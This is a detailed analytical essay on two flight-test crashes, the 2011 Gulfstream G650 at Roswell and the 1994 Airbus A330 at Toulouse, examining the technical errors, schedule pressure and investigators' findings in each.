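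Gulfstream's chief test pilot told the NTSB that the FAA's participation in the GIV and GV flights might explain the difference in attention. Those were certification tests, whereas the G650 was still in the company's own development programme. The NTSB also pointed to the different consequences, since the GIV had scraped its wingtip and the GV had landed hard, but the G650 had recovered both times without touching the ground. If the damage determined how seriously people took these events, Gulfstream may have failed to learn from the G650 events because the pilots recovered so well.

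One of the G650's mistaken numbers, a 2-degree correction for ground effect, also came from the GIV. Gulfstream had used it on several programmes, and wind tunnel tests of the G650 seemed to confirm it. A G650 aerodynamicist said the engineers could not refine the figure in flight because they expected the aircraft to always stay below the stall angle near the ground. Flights 88 and 132 had exceeded that angle and could have provided the missing measurement.

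### The warning margin

By April 2011 Gulfstream had made two changes that affected the stall warning, including the higher threshold for the stick shaker, which applied from 7 March. The warnings that had been spoiling test runs were probably caused by the low target speeds, which made the G650 fly at larger angles of attack and closer to a stall than Gulfstream's earlier aircraft.

The lead flight test engineer had also reduced the correction for ground effect from 2 degrees to about 1.6, and told a meeting about the change on 24 March. He based the new figure on flight test data, but apparently assumed that the wing's maximum lift was the same near the ground as in free air. Gulfstream's later analysis showed that it was lower near the ground. The NTSB found that the technical literature was contradictory, and that a peer-reviewed paper from 2007 supported his assumption.

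For the accident takeoff, the free-air stall angle was 14.7 degrees. Subtracting 1.6 degrees gave a predicted stall angle of 13.1 degrees near the ground. The table compares the old and new shaker settings with this prediction, the prediction the earlier 2-degree correction would have given, and the actual stall angle.

| Stall angle near the ground | Shaker at 11.6° (old setting) | Shaker at 12.3° (new setting) |
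|---|---|---|
| 13.1°, as Gulfstream predicted | 1.5° before the stall | 0.8° before the stall |
| 12.7°, with the earlier 2° correction | 1.1° before | 0.4° before |
| About 11.2°, the actual stall | 0.4° after | 1.1° after |

With the earlier correction, the new shaker setting would have left a margin of only 0.4 degrees, which might have made someone object. The smaller correction made the change look safer than it was. Not everyone realised that the margin was even as small as 0.8 degrees, because the engineers discussed the shaker setting as a percentage of the usable range. The head of the airplane performance group told investigators she had not known that going from 85 to 90 per cent would nearly halve the margin.

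The shaker's old setting would not have warned the crew in time either, because the wing stalled at an angle about 0.4 degrees below it. Raising the threshold was a mistake, but the crew got no warning before the stall mainly because of the wrong prediction. Gulfstream's later analysis put the true correction for ground effect at up to 3.25 degrees, about twice the figure the company had used. Howard and Donovan give a maximum of about 4 degrees.

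The wrong prediction of the stall angle would have mattered less if the takeoff speeds had been correct. The NTSB notes that a manufacturer can run such tests safely without knowing exactly how much ground effect lowers the stall angle, provided that the speeds are right. Trying to meet target speeds that were too low brought the pilots closer to the stall, and they could not tell how close because the predicted stall angle was wrong.

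### The runs of 2 April 2011

The first takeoff began at about 07:17. The crew worked through four test cards, two with both engines running and two with the right engine at idle. With both engines running, the target speed at 35 feet was V2 plus 10 knots.

| Test card | Flaps | Engines | Knots above target, run by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2C | 20° | Both | 4, 8, 7, 6 |
| 3A | 20° | Right at idle | 6, 5, 4 |
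| 6C | 10° | Both | 10, 12, 7 |
| 7A | 10° | Right at idle | 9, then the crash |

(The NTSB lists the second run as 6 knots over, but the speeds it gives, 148 and 156 knots, make the excess 8.)

Before the first run, the co-pilot asked whether they would abort at 11 degrees, the limit missing from the test cards, and the captain said yes. Nobody on board mentioned the limit again during the tests.

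The captain disliked the abrupt technique from Birmingham and thought the FAA would too. He pulled more smoothly and with less force, which made the aircraft more pleasant to fly but raised its nose more slowly. To keep the speed down at 35 feet, he had to shorten his pause at the 9-degree target before raising the nose further. On the third run of card 3A, he raised the nose above 9 degrees about 3.5 seconds earlier than on the previous two runs. The aircraft was 4 knots too fast, twice the tolerance, but this was the best result yet with an engine at idle, and the captain said, "We must be onto something now."

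Howard and Donovan say that the team regarded these runs with 20 degrees of flap as "good", and that errors in the speeds for 10 degrees made the later target unachievable. The overshoots were larger with 10 degrees of flap, but no run at either setting came within 2 knots of the target, so the team's apparent progress was towards a target that was wrong at both settings.

After the first run with 10 degrees of flap, an engineer in the telemetry trailer remarked that the target pitch was supposed to be 9 degrees. The lead flight test engineer, who had just reported 10.5, confirmed this. During a break, the co-pilot described the 9 degrees as "just like a thought, a goal to go toward". On the next run the captain held 9 degrees for about 3.5 seconds and was 12 knots too fast, the worst result of the day. He proposed barely pausing there, and the lead engineer agreed.

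On the next run, the third of card 6C, the captain raised the nose past 9 degrees before the aircraft left the ground. The pitch reached 11 degrees about half a second after liftoff and stayed between 11 and 11.5 degrees for about a second. The NTSB believes this pause probably prevented a stall. The engineer in the trailer called the pitch "a little high". The captain explained that they were trying to capture V2, and the lead engineer was pleased that the excess over V2 had fallen to 7 knots.

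The 11-degree limit could have made the most difference on the earlier run. If someone in the trailer had been watching for 11 degrees, with a clear rule that the limit applied until the aircraft was safely away from the ground, that run would have triggered a halt before anyone was hurt. The team would then have had to discuss whether the aircraft could reach V2 without exceeding the limit. On the final run, the limit was too close to the actual stall to protect the crew, as the aircraft passed 11 degrees only about a tenth of a second before the wing stalled.

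The next takeoff, the first of card 7A, showed the speed error. The nose reached 9 degrees about three seconds before the aircraft lifted off. The captain asked whether that was why "it didn't want to come up", and the co-pilot confirmed that it had taken that long. The G650 left the ground at 135 knots, only 1 knot below its V2 target, and still had to accelerate and climb to 35 feet, which it reached at 145 knots. Gulfstream's chief flight test engineer later called the 1-knot gap a "fairly obvious" sign that V2 was too low. The NTSB replied that nobody had noticed when some of that morning's earlier target speeds were just as close together.

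The crew discussed the result for less than a minute, and only as a matter of technique. The captain suggested "less of a pause", making the takeoff almost one continuous movement. "I don't know how else we're gonna do it", he said. The lead engineer then said the next run was "probably the last takeoff". That remark is weak evidence of haste, because his next words were about calling the fuel truck, and nobody mentions the certification deadline in the NTSB's transcript of the last ten minutes. Earlier that morning, the engineer had said he hoped to spend the day finding a technique they liked.

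### The final run

The last takeoff began at 09:33. The co-pilot pulled the right engine back to idle at about 105 knots. The captain raised the nose at 127 knots and did not pause at 9 degrees of pitch. The right wheels left the runway at 09:33:50.3, and two tenths of a second later the right outer wing stalled at an angle of attack of about 11.2 degrees.

The aircraft was already rolling to the right, and it kept rolling after the captain corrected with the wheel and rudder. The stick shaker started 1.7 seconds after the stall. The captain pushed the column forward, as pilots learn to do, and the shaker stopped after 0.6 seconds, although the wing was still stalled. By then the right wingtip was touching the runway. When the shaker started again, he pulled back, which was the wrong response to a stall. The NTSB considered the crew's actions understandable, given the contradictory cues and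 the few seconds available, and thought it highly unlikely that any control input at that point could have prevented the aircraft from hitting the ground.

The G650 slid off the right side of the runway and hit a concrete structure used for electrical access. The collision broke open the fuel tanks, and fire consumed the cabin. All four people aboard, two pilots and two flight test engineers, died of smoke inhalation and burns. The NTSB judged the impact itself survivable. Investigators found three of the four out of their seats, two of them near the main door, which was the only usable exit. They could not determine whether anyone had tried to open it.

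The airport's fire service had offered to stand by during tests. Gulfstream did not ask it to, and did not tell the firefighters that some tests were high-risk. Photographs show the first fire vehicle at the aircraft about four minutes after the crash. The NTSB said a faster response might not have changed the outcome.

Gulfstream later repeated the takeoff tests with higher speeds and a stall warning that accounts for height above the ground. To meet the 6,000-foot guarantee at those speeds, it modified the takeoff technique and increased the engines' maximum takeoff thrust by 5 per cent.

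## Gulfstream G650, 2011: how the certification schedule affected reviews and oversight

Gulfstream had five years, until 28 September 2011, to obtain a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, under the safety rules in force when it began the process. After that date, it could still have had the G650 certified, but it would have had to do extra work to meet newer requirements as well. The company had also publicly promised certification by the third quarter of 2011 and delivery of the first production aircraft by the end of that year.

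### A deadline that did not move

The programme fell behind well before the crash. In October 2010 Gulfstream planned to finish its own takeoff and landing tests in November and to have the FAA's done by February 2011. But work on the aircraft's systems ran late, and the company finished only half of its tests in November. On 1 April 2011, the day before the crash, it told the FAA that it expected to submit the paperwork for the FAA's takeoff and landing tests on 23 April. The intermediate dates had slipped by about five months but the final date had not moved, so each delay left less time for the remaining work.

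In July 2010 the manager of the FAA's Atlanta office, which oversaw the certification tests, asked Gulfstream to adjust the schedule so that the work could proceed "without compromises to safety or quality". Gulfstream sent a revised schedule in January 2011, which the office's G650 project manager considered ambitious but not overly aggressive. By March the project manager was worried that working fast enough to meet it could cause quality and safety problems.

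On 25 March Gulfstream asked the FAA to authorise the stall-speed tests in two parts, because a setback with the flight control system would otherwise delay them. The FAA's Atlanta office refused on 31 March. In a letter that the NTSB quotes, the office complained that Gulfstream had admitted "unofficially" that dates were slipping while its official schedule still showed "a pace that has proven to be unrealistic". The office advised the company to be ready to apply for an extension. Gulfstream had not formally replied when the aircraft crashed two days later.

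These letters are unusually good evidence of a deadline problem because the FAA wrote them before the accident, without hindsight. But they concerned certification, and the FAA could not stop the company's own tests at Roswell.

When investigators interviewed Gulfstream's staff, those in more senior positions tended to view the schedule more favorably. The vice president in charge of the G650 called it "aggressive but achievable", and the director of flight test thought it reasonable. The head of the flight test engineering group said that flight test staff considered it unrealistic and that the 23 April date could not be met. The head of the airplane performance group, who was in the telemetry trailer when the aircraft crashed, said there "just seemed to be pressure to continue tests, to continue flying".

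The G650's director of flight sciences said he had expected the schedule to slip, but that management avoided extending it because "people would take it a little bit easier". By his account, Gulfstream kept the date partly to make people work faster. Before the crash, no senior official had proposed going beyond the five-year window.

Another engineer, who was responsible for flight testing across the G650 programme and was not on the aircraft, said he had warned senior managers that the schedule left no room for anything to go wrong. He said they were willing to accept the risk. This was probably the risk of missing the deadline rather than a risk to safety, since his warning was about the deadline.

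### One engineer with too many jobs

Gulfstream issued a formal flight-test manual in 1995 and last updated it in 1998. Its author, then the director of flight test, wanted some engineers to run the tests and others to analyse the data, partly to help the GV programme keep up its fast pace. By 2011 Gulfstream no longer divided the work this way. Its test pilots and engineers were unfamiliar with the manual, and two senior executives knew it was out of date.

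The lead flight test engineer for the takeoff tests developed the test plan, oversaw the test cards, led the briefings, conducted the tests from the cabin and wrote them up. In the weeks before the crash, he was also looking for a takeoff technique that would meet the performance guarantee, preparing for flights with simulated ice on the aircraft, and sitting on a board investigating a fault in the yaw damper.

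The results of the minimum-speed tests of November 2010 could have shown that V2 was too low, but he finished drafting his report on them only about a week before the crash. The NTSB thought that his other duties had probably delayed him, and that a second engineer could have done the analysis while he prepared for the next tests. The airplane performance group had analysed some other takeoff data on its own initiative, but two of its senior engineers said that the flight test department was clearly responsible for the minimum-speed results.

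Gulfstream's procedures did not require this analysis to be finished before the takeoff tests. Large engineering projects often use control gates, where a technical manager confirms that the necessary work is complete before the next phase begins, but Gulfstream had no adequate gate here. The head of the flight test engineering group believed the report did not have to be final as long as the flight test engineers could look at the data. That would have been reasonable if the people who set the target speeds had also looked at the data, but they had not.

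No one outside the performance group checked its calculations either. The principal engineer for airplane performance said the company had not used a dynamic simulation to validate the speeds because of the "upfront work" and "effort involved". Three days before the crash, the co-pilot and the lead flight test engineer practised takeoffs in Gulfstream's simulator, but nobody used it to check whether the speeds were achievable.

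On the day of the crash, the second flight test engineer on board was standing in for a colleague and had never taken part in the G650's takeoff and landing tests. The lead engineer therefore took over monitoring the flight control system, normally the second engineer's job, while also conducting the test. When he asked the second engineer, who had been quiet, how he was doing, the second engineer replied that he was "just logging and checking". In the trailer, the head of the performance group assumed the lead engineer was watching the pitch angle as well.

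### Reviews that did not take place

Gulfstream's flight test safety review board included managers, engineers and pilots. About 30 people, among them the four who later died, attended its meeting on 7 October 2010, where the lead flight test engineer presented the test plan and the hazards. The manual described risk assessment as "an ongoing cycle of examination, description and review by a safety review board", but Gulfstream did not reconvene the board after either of the uncommanded rolls.

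The October meeting came before the first roll and before the changes to the stick shaker, the predicted stall angle and the target nose angle. At a meeting on 24 March 2011, engineers agreed to keep the higher shaker setting, but this was not a board meeting. According to Gulfstream, performance engineers, flight test engineers and the specialists who developed the stall warning's algorithms attended. The vice president who co-chaired the board also did not learn of the new correction for ground effect until after the accident.

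Gulfstream had a system for reporting design problems but no formal one for reporting events during test flights. It also had no adequate process to make sure that senior engineers reviewed an unexpected event before testing continued. The director of flight test heard about the March roll only a few days before the crash, although the chief flight test engineer thought that serious safety issues would probably reach senior managers fairly quickly. The vice president in charge of the G650, that vice president's superior and the director of flight sciences said that nobody had told them about either roll.

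Staff gave conflicting reasons for not convening a safety review board after the March roll. Some thought a working yaw damper would have prevented the roll, while others thought the pilot had raised the nose too far again. A safety review board did investigate the yaw damper fault that month. The fault had appeared on 3 March, when the aircraft drifted right on the runway with an FAA pilot flying. The rudder could not correct the drift, and the crew aborted the takeoff.

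Gulfstream could therefore find time for a formal review under the same deadline. This supports the chief test pilot's suggestion that people took events more seriously when the FAA was involved. It is also evidence that the schedule alone did not prevent reviews, although the drift was harder to blame on the pilot.

Some of the weaknesses were much older than the deadline. Gulfstream had abolished the post of chief safety officer in about 2002 because, according to a senior vice president, the officer did not have enough work. The company later developed a safety management system for other kinds of flying but did not extend it to flight testing. The vice president of flight operations attributed this to a lack of relevant guidance. The rush to certify the G650 did not cause these gaps, but they left the programme with little protection against schedule pressure.

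### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB's press release of 10 October 2012, *Aggressive Test Flight Schedule, Overlooked Errors Led to Stall and Crash*, puts the schedule first in its title. According to AIN's *NTSB* (2012), a news report published the next day, the board blamed the crash on Gulfstream's rush to complete its flight tests.

In its formal finding, the NTSB cited the schedule only as part of a contributing factor. It determined that the probable cause was a stall and the roll that followed, which resulted from three failures. Gulfstream had not properly developed, validated and corrected the takeoff speeds, the test team had made increasingly aggressive attempts to reach speeds that were too low, and the company had not adequately investigated the earlier rolls. The contributing factor was that Gulfstream had failed to manage the programme effectively, pursuing an aggressive schedule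 without making sure that it had defined people's roles, planned and supervised the engineering, identified the hazards and put working safeguards in place.

The board concluded that Gulfstream's focus on the planned certification date had caused schedule pressure, and that the company lacked robust processes to counterbalance it. The board was more cautious about the effects. It thought the pressure and weak processes together made people keen to keep the programme moving and reluctant to challenge key assumptions, and that this "likely contributed" to the main errors.

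Deborah Hersman, then the NTSB's chairman, put it more strongly. According to AVweb's *NTSB*, she said that the two earlier close calls "should have prompted a yellow flag", but that the programme "continued full speed ahead". The second remark is not quite fair to what happened after the March roll, because Gulfstream suspended engine-out takeoffs until the yaw damper was available again. The damper was back on 18 March, but the company did not resume those takeoffs until 2 April. The team had almost three weeks to investigate the roll, though the lead engineer was busy with other work for much of that time.

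### How far the schedule explains the errors

The deadline and the lapses in Gulfstream's checks are well documented. The claim that the deadline contributed to the lapses depends largely on the NTSB's judgement, which drew on interviews with the people involved. The table lists the six errors that the NTSB thought were probably due in part to schedule pressure, and assesses the evidence for each.

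| Error | Explanation on record | Evidence that the schedule mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the takeoff tests before anyone had finished analysing the minimum-speed data | Engineers thought they could work from the data without a final report | Fairly strong: the analyst was overloaded and Gulfstream went ahead anyway |
| Setting the target speeds without properly considering those data | The performance group thought the analysis was another department's job | Moderate: the report was late, but responsibilities were also poorly organised |
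| Experimenting with technique instead of analysing why the aircraft kept exceeding V2 | Staff believed a better technique would bring the speeds down | Moderate: the performance guarantee created the same incentive |
| Lowering the target nose angle without checking the effect on the speeds | Neither engineer realised that the speeds would have to change | Weak: this was mainly a technical oversight, made at an informal meeting |
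| Adding the 11-degree limit without defining it on the test cards | None | Moderate: the lead engineer announced it only the day before |
| Accepting simple explanations for the two rolls | Staff thought they understood the causes | Moderate: staff described pressure to keep flying, but had technical reasons too |

The NTSB does not quote anyone citing the deadline as a reason for any of these errors. The principal engineer's remark about the effort involved in a simulation comes closest, but people avoid extra work for other reasons too. Gulfstream's request to split the stall-speed tests shows that it was willing to change its approach to save time, but the FAA refused the request, which had no direct connection with the crash.

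The interviews also contain some evidence that haste was not the main cause of the mistakes about the rolls. Months after the crash, when key staff had had plenty of time to get the facts right, they still misunderstood some details of both flights, including the angles of attack at which the rolls began.

In a blog post, *Gulfstream G650 Accident Report* (2012), a Gulfstream pilot who read the NTSB's whole public file accepts that the programme was behind schedule but argues that Gulfstream's main difficulty was meeting the performance figures in its sales contracts, which carried financial penalties. The NTSB partly supports him, since it found that trying to meet the takeoff guarantee distracted the company from asking whether its target speeds were sound. But the guarantee does not explain why the analysis of the minimum-speed tests was so late, or why takeoff testing went ahead without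 it.

He also points out that a stall is much easier to recognise afterwards than during a test programme. That is generally a reasonable caution, but the pilots of the March flight had attributed the roll to a stall before they left the cockpit.

The evidence that schedule pressure affected the G650 programme is good, but the evidence that it affected any single decision is much weaker. It is strongest where Gulfstream went ahead without finishing an analysis, and weakest where engineers misunderstood the aerodynamics.

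### Gulfstream's response

In its submission to the NTSB, dated 21 May 2012, Gulfstream accepted "full responsibility" for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. It admitted, however, that the schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. Gulfstream thereby conceded most of what it had denied, because the NTSB thought the pressure did its harm through this kind of reluctance.

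By then Gulfstream had made many changes. An outside audit in the summer of 2011 had found that it needed a stronger safety culture. Thurber (2012), in *Gulfstream's Party Submission on G650 Crash Published*, reports that the company created the post of aviation safety officer, who reported directly to the president, and held more detailed and frequent safety review boards. It also reissued the neglected manual, with a section on reporting accidents and incidents.

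Gulfstream also adopted a stopping rule similar to the US Navy's. If the aircraft behaved differently from the simulation in certain ways during a takeoff test, the team would stop and review the data. If the team could not immediately find and correct the cause, testing would remain suspended until someone had explained the problem satisfactorily. The NTSB found it difficult to assess the new safety system because the work was still in progress. None of the changes that the NTSB or Thurber describes concerned how Gulfstream sets or revises deadlines.

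Gulfstream had poor relations with the investigators. According to AVweb's *NTSB, Gulfstream At Odds In Investigation*, Hersman criticised the company for breaching a data quarantine, losing a hard drive and causing delays. Gulfstream's president, Larry Flynn, blamed the missing drive on an employee's error and said he was concerned about how the NTSB handled trade secrets. The drive contained telemetry, so its loss probably does not affect the evidence about the schedule, which comes mostly from letters and interviews.

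### The delay after the crash

Gulfstream grounded its four remaining G650 test aircraft after the crash. They flew again in late May 2011, but the company did not resume takeoff and landing tests until December. It reported in March 2012 that it had successfully repeated its own tests, and in June that the FAA's tests were complete. The G650 received its type certificate on 7 September 2012, just over 11 months after the original deadline.

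Gulfstream's public statements made the delay look smaller. In November 2011 the FAA granted the aircraft a provisional certificate, which allowed the company to start fitting out cabins. Gulfstream (2011) announced that customer deliveries would begin in the second quarter of 2012, "as originally planned". The company handed over 12 unfinished aircraft in late 2011, according to AIN's *Gulfstream G650 Crosses the Certification Finish Line* (2012). But in September 2012 it had still not delivered any finished aircraft, so it had also missed the second-quarter date.

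Gulfstream would probably have missed its deadline even without the crash, which killed four people, so haste may not account for the whole one-year delay. The test fleet had flown 1,570 hours by the time of the crash, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim On G650 Crash*, about 17 months after the G650's first flight. By July 2012 the total was over 3,800 hours, according to AviationPros' *Gulfstream G650 Closing in on Certification* (2012). If certification needed close to that many hours, Gulfstream would have had to fly more than 2,200 hours in the six months left before the deadline, about four times its average rate up to the crash. This estimate is rough because the later total includes tests that Gulfstream repeated after the crash, and because the fleet was smaller at first.

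Even without the crash, Gulfstream would have had to spend time correcting the target speeds, and it would have needed a new takeoff technique and more thrust to keep its performance guarantee. The eight-month break in takeoff testing is probably a better measure of the delay caused by the crash than the full year, though it also included work the company would have had to do anyway.

Gulfstream did not get a certificate within the five-year window, so it had to do the extra work of meeting the newer safety requirements, which its schedule would have avoided.

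## Airbus A330, 1994: an autopilot test at low altitude

On 30 June 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse, France, less than a minute after taking off to test a modified autopilot. All seven people aboard died. As in the G650 crash, the takeoff included a simulated engine failure close to the ground. But the Toulouse crew was repeating a test that had gone well earlier that afternoon, rather than straining to reach a target, and the evidence that haste played any part is much weaker.

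A commission within the DGA, the French military body that investigates test-flight accidents, published an interim report about a month later. Its conclusions were provisional but detailed enough to show what went wrong.

### What the crew was testing

In a Category III landing, the autopilot lands an aircraft in extremely poor visibility. The autopilot must also be able to abandon the landing at the last moment and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Airbus wanted Category III approval for the A330 with Pratt & Whitney engines. The A330s already in airline service had General Electric engines, and different engines require separate certification. According to The Independent's *Airbus crash report points to human error* (1994), the Pratt & Whitney version already had approval for less demanding Category II landings.

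The aviation journalist Learmount (1994) reported on a bulletin that Airbus sent to airlines after the crash. The bulletin said the test was to evaluate an experimental autopilot system "at the limits of the flight envelope", the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. The aircraft was very light, at 145 tonnes, and its centre of gravity was as far back as the rules allowed, which makes the nose rise more readily. After takeoff the crew was to engage the autopilot and simulate an engine failure by reducing the left engine to idle and switching off its hydraulic circuit.

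The captain was Nick Warner, Airbus's chief test pilot. His co-pilot, Michel Cais, was a training captain at the airline Air Inter who had been working with Airbus's training organisation. Australian Aviation, a magazine that summarised the commission's report in October 1994, notes that Cais was not a qualified test pilot. Jean-Pierre Petit was the flight test engineer. The four other people aboard included two Alitalia pilots.

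### The earlier runs

The crew had reason to feel confident. In *VMCA A330 Accident*, a post on a pilots' forum, Farley (2001) states that Warner and Petit had flown all the manoeuvres satisfactorily the day before with the centre of gravity at its forward limit. John Farley, a former chief test pilot and a friend of Warner's, was not reporting an official finding, but his account fits a remark in the cockpit recording, apparently by Petit, that compares the aircraft's behaviour with "yesterday". Moving from the forward limit to the aft one also followed the build-up approach.

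On 30 June Warner flew the first takeoff himself and completed the engine-failure test successfully. Two go-arounds followed, each with a simulated engine failure. *Annexe 1* of the commission's report transcribes the cockpit voice recorder for the last half hour of the flight. After the first go-around, Petit apparently told the pilots that it had begun at 8 feet and that the aircraft had come within 4 feet of the runway. For the second, the crew activated a modified control law, which changed how the autopilot used pitch to manage speed. Warner thought any difference was subtle. The crew then made an automatic landing with one engine at idle.

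These successes were weaker evidence about the final takeoff than they may have seemed. An aircraft is more stable in pitch when its centre of gravity is forward, so the previous day's flights could not show how readily the nose would rise with the centre of gravity at its aft limit. The first takeoff on 30 June was a closer comparison, but on the final takeoff the crew used the modified control law for the first time, and Cais flew instead of Warner.

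### Preparing for the last takeoff

After landing, the crew turned the aircraft round on the runway to take off in the opposite direction. The transcript carries a warning to interpret it with extreme caution, because it omits gestures and some of the speech, but it gives an idea of how brief the preparation was. About two and a half minutes before the aircraft starts to lift its nose, Warner first mentions that Cais will fly the takeoff. The test engineer then describes the engine-failure test, and the crew reports ready for takeoff less than a minute and a half later.

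The division of tasks was also unclear. Warner told Cais to raise the nose, let the speed increase and "put the Auto Pilot one in", which suggests that Cais was to engage the autopilot. He then said one engine would come back to idle and that he himself would switch off the hydraulics. During the test, Warner engaged the autopilot, brought the engine back to idle and switched off the hydraulics while Cais flew.

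The crew also departed from the written test order, which specified a reduced thrust setting called Flex 49. As they prepared to take off, Cais asked "toujours TOGA hein?" ("still TOGA, right?"). TOGA, short for takeoff/go-around, is maximum thrust. Warner told him to be careful with the power at first because of the centre of gravity, and then to go to full power. The crew could have noticed the wrong setting then, but perhaps they missed it because they had just flown two go-arounds, for which TOGA is the normal setting.

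Two other settings were unsuitable. The trim, which sets the aircraft's tendency to raise or lower its nose, was at 2.2 degrees nose-up. This was within the permitted range, but zero would have been better with the weight so far aft. The autopilot's selected altitude was 2,000 feet, left over from an earlier phase of the flight. It may date from 26 minutes before, when an air traffic controller cleared the crew to that height for an approach. The pilots checked the flaps, speeds and spoilers, but nobody in the transcript mentions the trim or the selected altitude.

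### From takeoff to impact

The times below come from the transcript, counted from Warner's call to rotate, or raise the nose.

| Seconds after the call | Event in the cockpit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Warner tells Cais to rotate |
| 5 | Warner calls 150 knots and asks for the landing gear up |
| 7 | Warner tries to engage the autopilot, then tries again |
| 11 | Warner announces the simulated engine failure |
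| 14 | Warner notes the hydraulic pump fault |
| 19 | Warner says he does not know what has happened |
| 22 | Warner says "that's not correct" and takes control |
| 23 | An automatic voice warns about the speed, and the autopilot's disconnection alarm sounds |
| 28 | The stall warning sounds, and Petit apparently tells the pilots to watch the speed |
| 32 | An automatic voice warns that the aircraft is descending too fast |
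| 39 | The stall warning sounds for the last time |

According to Airbus's bulletin, the plane crashed 35 seconds after liftoff, which fits the transcript better than the 45 seconds reported in Australian Aviation.

Cais raised the nose "firmly and very fast", according to the commission. In its account of what followed, reproduced by the aircraft accident archive BAAA, he stopped pulling when the nose was between 12 and 18 degrees above the horizon, but it kept rising to 29 degrees. On the first takeoff, Warner had raised it to 14.5 degrees. In its bulletin, Airbus made the steep climb sound intentional, writing that pitch was "driven up to 28°" to hold 150 knots. The commission instead listed the rapid rotation among the causes of the accident, and thought that the trim and centre of gravity had increased the risk of raising the nose too far.

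The autopilot took several attempts to engage and then needed two seconds to become active, because Cais was still pressing lightly on his sidestick. The nose came down from 29 degrees to 25, as the crew expected. Then the autopilot changed to altitude capture, the mode that levels an aircraft off at the selected altitude.

An aircraft that is climbing fast has to start levelling off well below its selected altitude. This aircraft was light and climbing on maximum thrust, with only 2,000 feet selected, so the autopilot entered altitude capture mode within seconds of takeoff. But the left engine was now at idle and the rate of climb was falling. Airbus believed that the autopilot raised the nose again to maintain the climb that altitude capture required. This slowed the aircraft, and the autopilot had no pitch limit in this mode. The nose reached 32 or 33 degrees and the speed fell to 100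 knots. The modified control law that the takeoff was meant to test had barely begun to operate.

With one engine at full power and the other at idle, the pilots could keep the A330 straight only at 118 knots or more. Below that speed, the rudder could not counteract the uneven thrust, and the aircraft rolled to the left. Warner reduced the right engine to idle to even out the thrust, but the speed was still falling. Airbus said the pilots lost control at about 90 knots, and Australian Aviation gives the lowest speed as 77 knots. The aircraft banked to about 110 degrees, past the vertical, and its nose dropped to 43 degrees below the horizon.

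Warner regained control, but the aircraft had climbed to only 1,278 feet. It hit the ground with its nose still 15 degrees down. Farley estimates that Warner needed another 400 feet to recover.

The commission found that Warner might have avoided the crash if he had disconnected the autopilot four seconds earlier. By the transcript's timings, that was when he first said he did not know what had happened, about five seconds after he finished shutting down the hydraulics. The criticism that he reacted too slowly is correct in that sense, but he had very little time.

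### What the commission found

The commission attributed the accident to a combination of eight initial causes and four contributing factors, none of which would have caused it alone. The table lists all twelve, and its last column adds an interpretation that is not the commission's.

| Factor | Commission's category | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum thrust instead of Flex 49 | Initial | Crew action |
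| Centre of gravity very far aft | Initial | Test preparation |
| Trim too far nose-up | Initial | Crew action |
| Selected altitude of 2,000 feet | Initial | Test preparation |
| Imprecise and late definition of the test and of each pilot's tasks | Initial | Test preparation |
| Very rapid rotation | Initial | Crew action |
| Captain occupied with test tasks just after takeoff | Initial | Test preparation |
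| No pitch protection in altitude capture | Initial | Design |
| Crew unable to identify the autopilot's mode | Contributing | Design and crew action |
| Crew's confidence in how the aircraft would react | Contributing | Crew action |
| Flight test engineer's late reaction to the changing speed and other parameters | Contributing | Crew action |
| Captain's delay in reacting | Contributing | Crew action |

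The Independent's headline, "Airbus crash report points to human error", reflects how many of the report's items concern the crew, but not what caused them. Learmount (1994), in *A330 crash caused by series of small errors*, reports the commission's view that the missing protection "played a critical role". The autopilot had this protection in its other modes, so the pilots had some reason to trust it. Learmount also reports that they could not identify the mode because the display no longer showed it at such a steep angle.

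Poor preparation partly explains why the crew seemed slow to react. Warner was both commanding the aircraft and carrying out the test, so for several seconds he was not monitoring the flight. He had given the takeoff to Cais, who had no test qualifications. If Cais had known exactly which tasks were his and at what speed to take over, he could have acted as a check on the autopilot while Warner was busy.

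Airbus's bulletin explained the delay differently, claiming that the crew "immediately identified" the change in speed and pitch but let it develop, "most probably" to record it properly. This is hard to reconcile with the transcript, in which Warner says he does not know what has happened. He may have watched for a second or two out of professional interest before becoming confused. In either case, a minimum speed fixed in advance, with someone assigned to call it, would have given the crew a reason to disconnect the autopilot without first understanding the problem. The commission's list of causes does not mention such a stopping rule.

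The twelve factors do not include the test's height above the ground either. Airbus's chairman, Jean Pierson, said shortly after the crash that the aircraft had been flying too low, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus To Brief Customer In Wake Of A330 Test-Flight Crash* (1994). Australian Aviation also questioned whether it was wise to run such tests at very low altitude. Airbus had to test automatic landings and last-moment go-arounds near the runway, but it is less clear why the crew could not have first tried the modified control law at a safe height, with an engine at idle.

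The presence of guests suggests that Airbus did not regard the flight as especially dangerous. The guests did not cause the crash, but they may have taken some of Warner's attention. Between runs, he explained cockpit displays and the new control law in English to someone the transcript does not identify. The commission questioned why passengers were aboard.

### The evidence on haste

The commission did not list schedule pressure, fatigue or the captain's workload among the causes, though its report discussed fatigue and workload. Before the test flight, which ended at 17:41, Warner had already flown an A321 demonstration, supervised a simulator session and attended two meetings, one of them a briefing for journalists. Australian Aviation reports that the demonstration was for Northwest Airlines pilots and that he also had marketing commitments with a Japanese television crew.

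The commission concluded that Warner must have been tired. His diary makes that a reasonable inference, but the published accounts give no measure of his tiredness and do not show which mistake resulted from it. Farley, writing seven years later, remembered the enquiry as concentrating on Warner's excessive workload, but its list of causes does not reflect that focus.

There were some deadlines and costs in the background, which meets the first requirement of the standard of evidence. The Independent's *Fatal jet test will not be repeated* described the flight as one of the last parts of the certification process, which problems with the Pratt & Whitney engine's reverse thrust had already delayed. An unnamed industry source told the newspaper that it was very unusual for Airbus to be late in finishing certification and therefore in delivering its first aircraft. But the existing Category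 II approval suggests that this test affected how widely airlines could use the aircraft in bad weather, not whether they could fly it at all.

Thai Airways had eight A330s with these engines on order. Airbus also owed it a replacement for an aircraft damaged when its tail struck the ground during a test flight on 7 December 1993. Australian Aviation's *Stop Press* gives November 1994, about four months after the crash, as the original start of Thai's deliveries. Thai reviewed its orders and postponed the deliveries, though possibly only after the accident. Airbus therefore had commercial reasons to finish certification, but nothing connects those reasons to decisions made on the afternoon of 30 June.

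The second requirement, a documented departure from the protocol, is easier to meet. The crew used maximum thrust when the test order specified Flex 49. The pre-flight briefing was also incomplete, but it is less certain that this broke a rule. The commission later recommended a formal briefing before every test flight, even a routine one, which suggests that none had been required.

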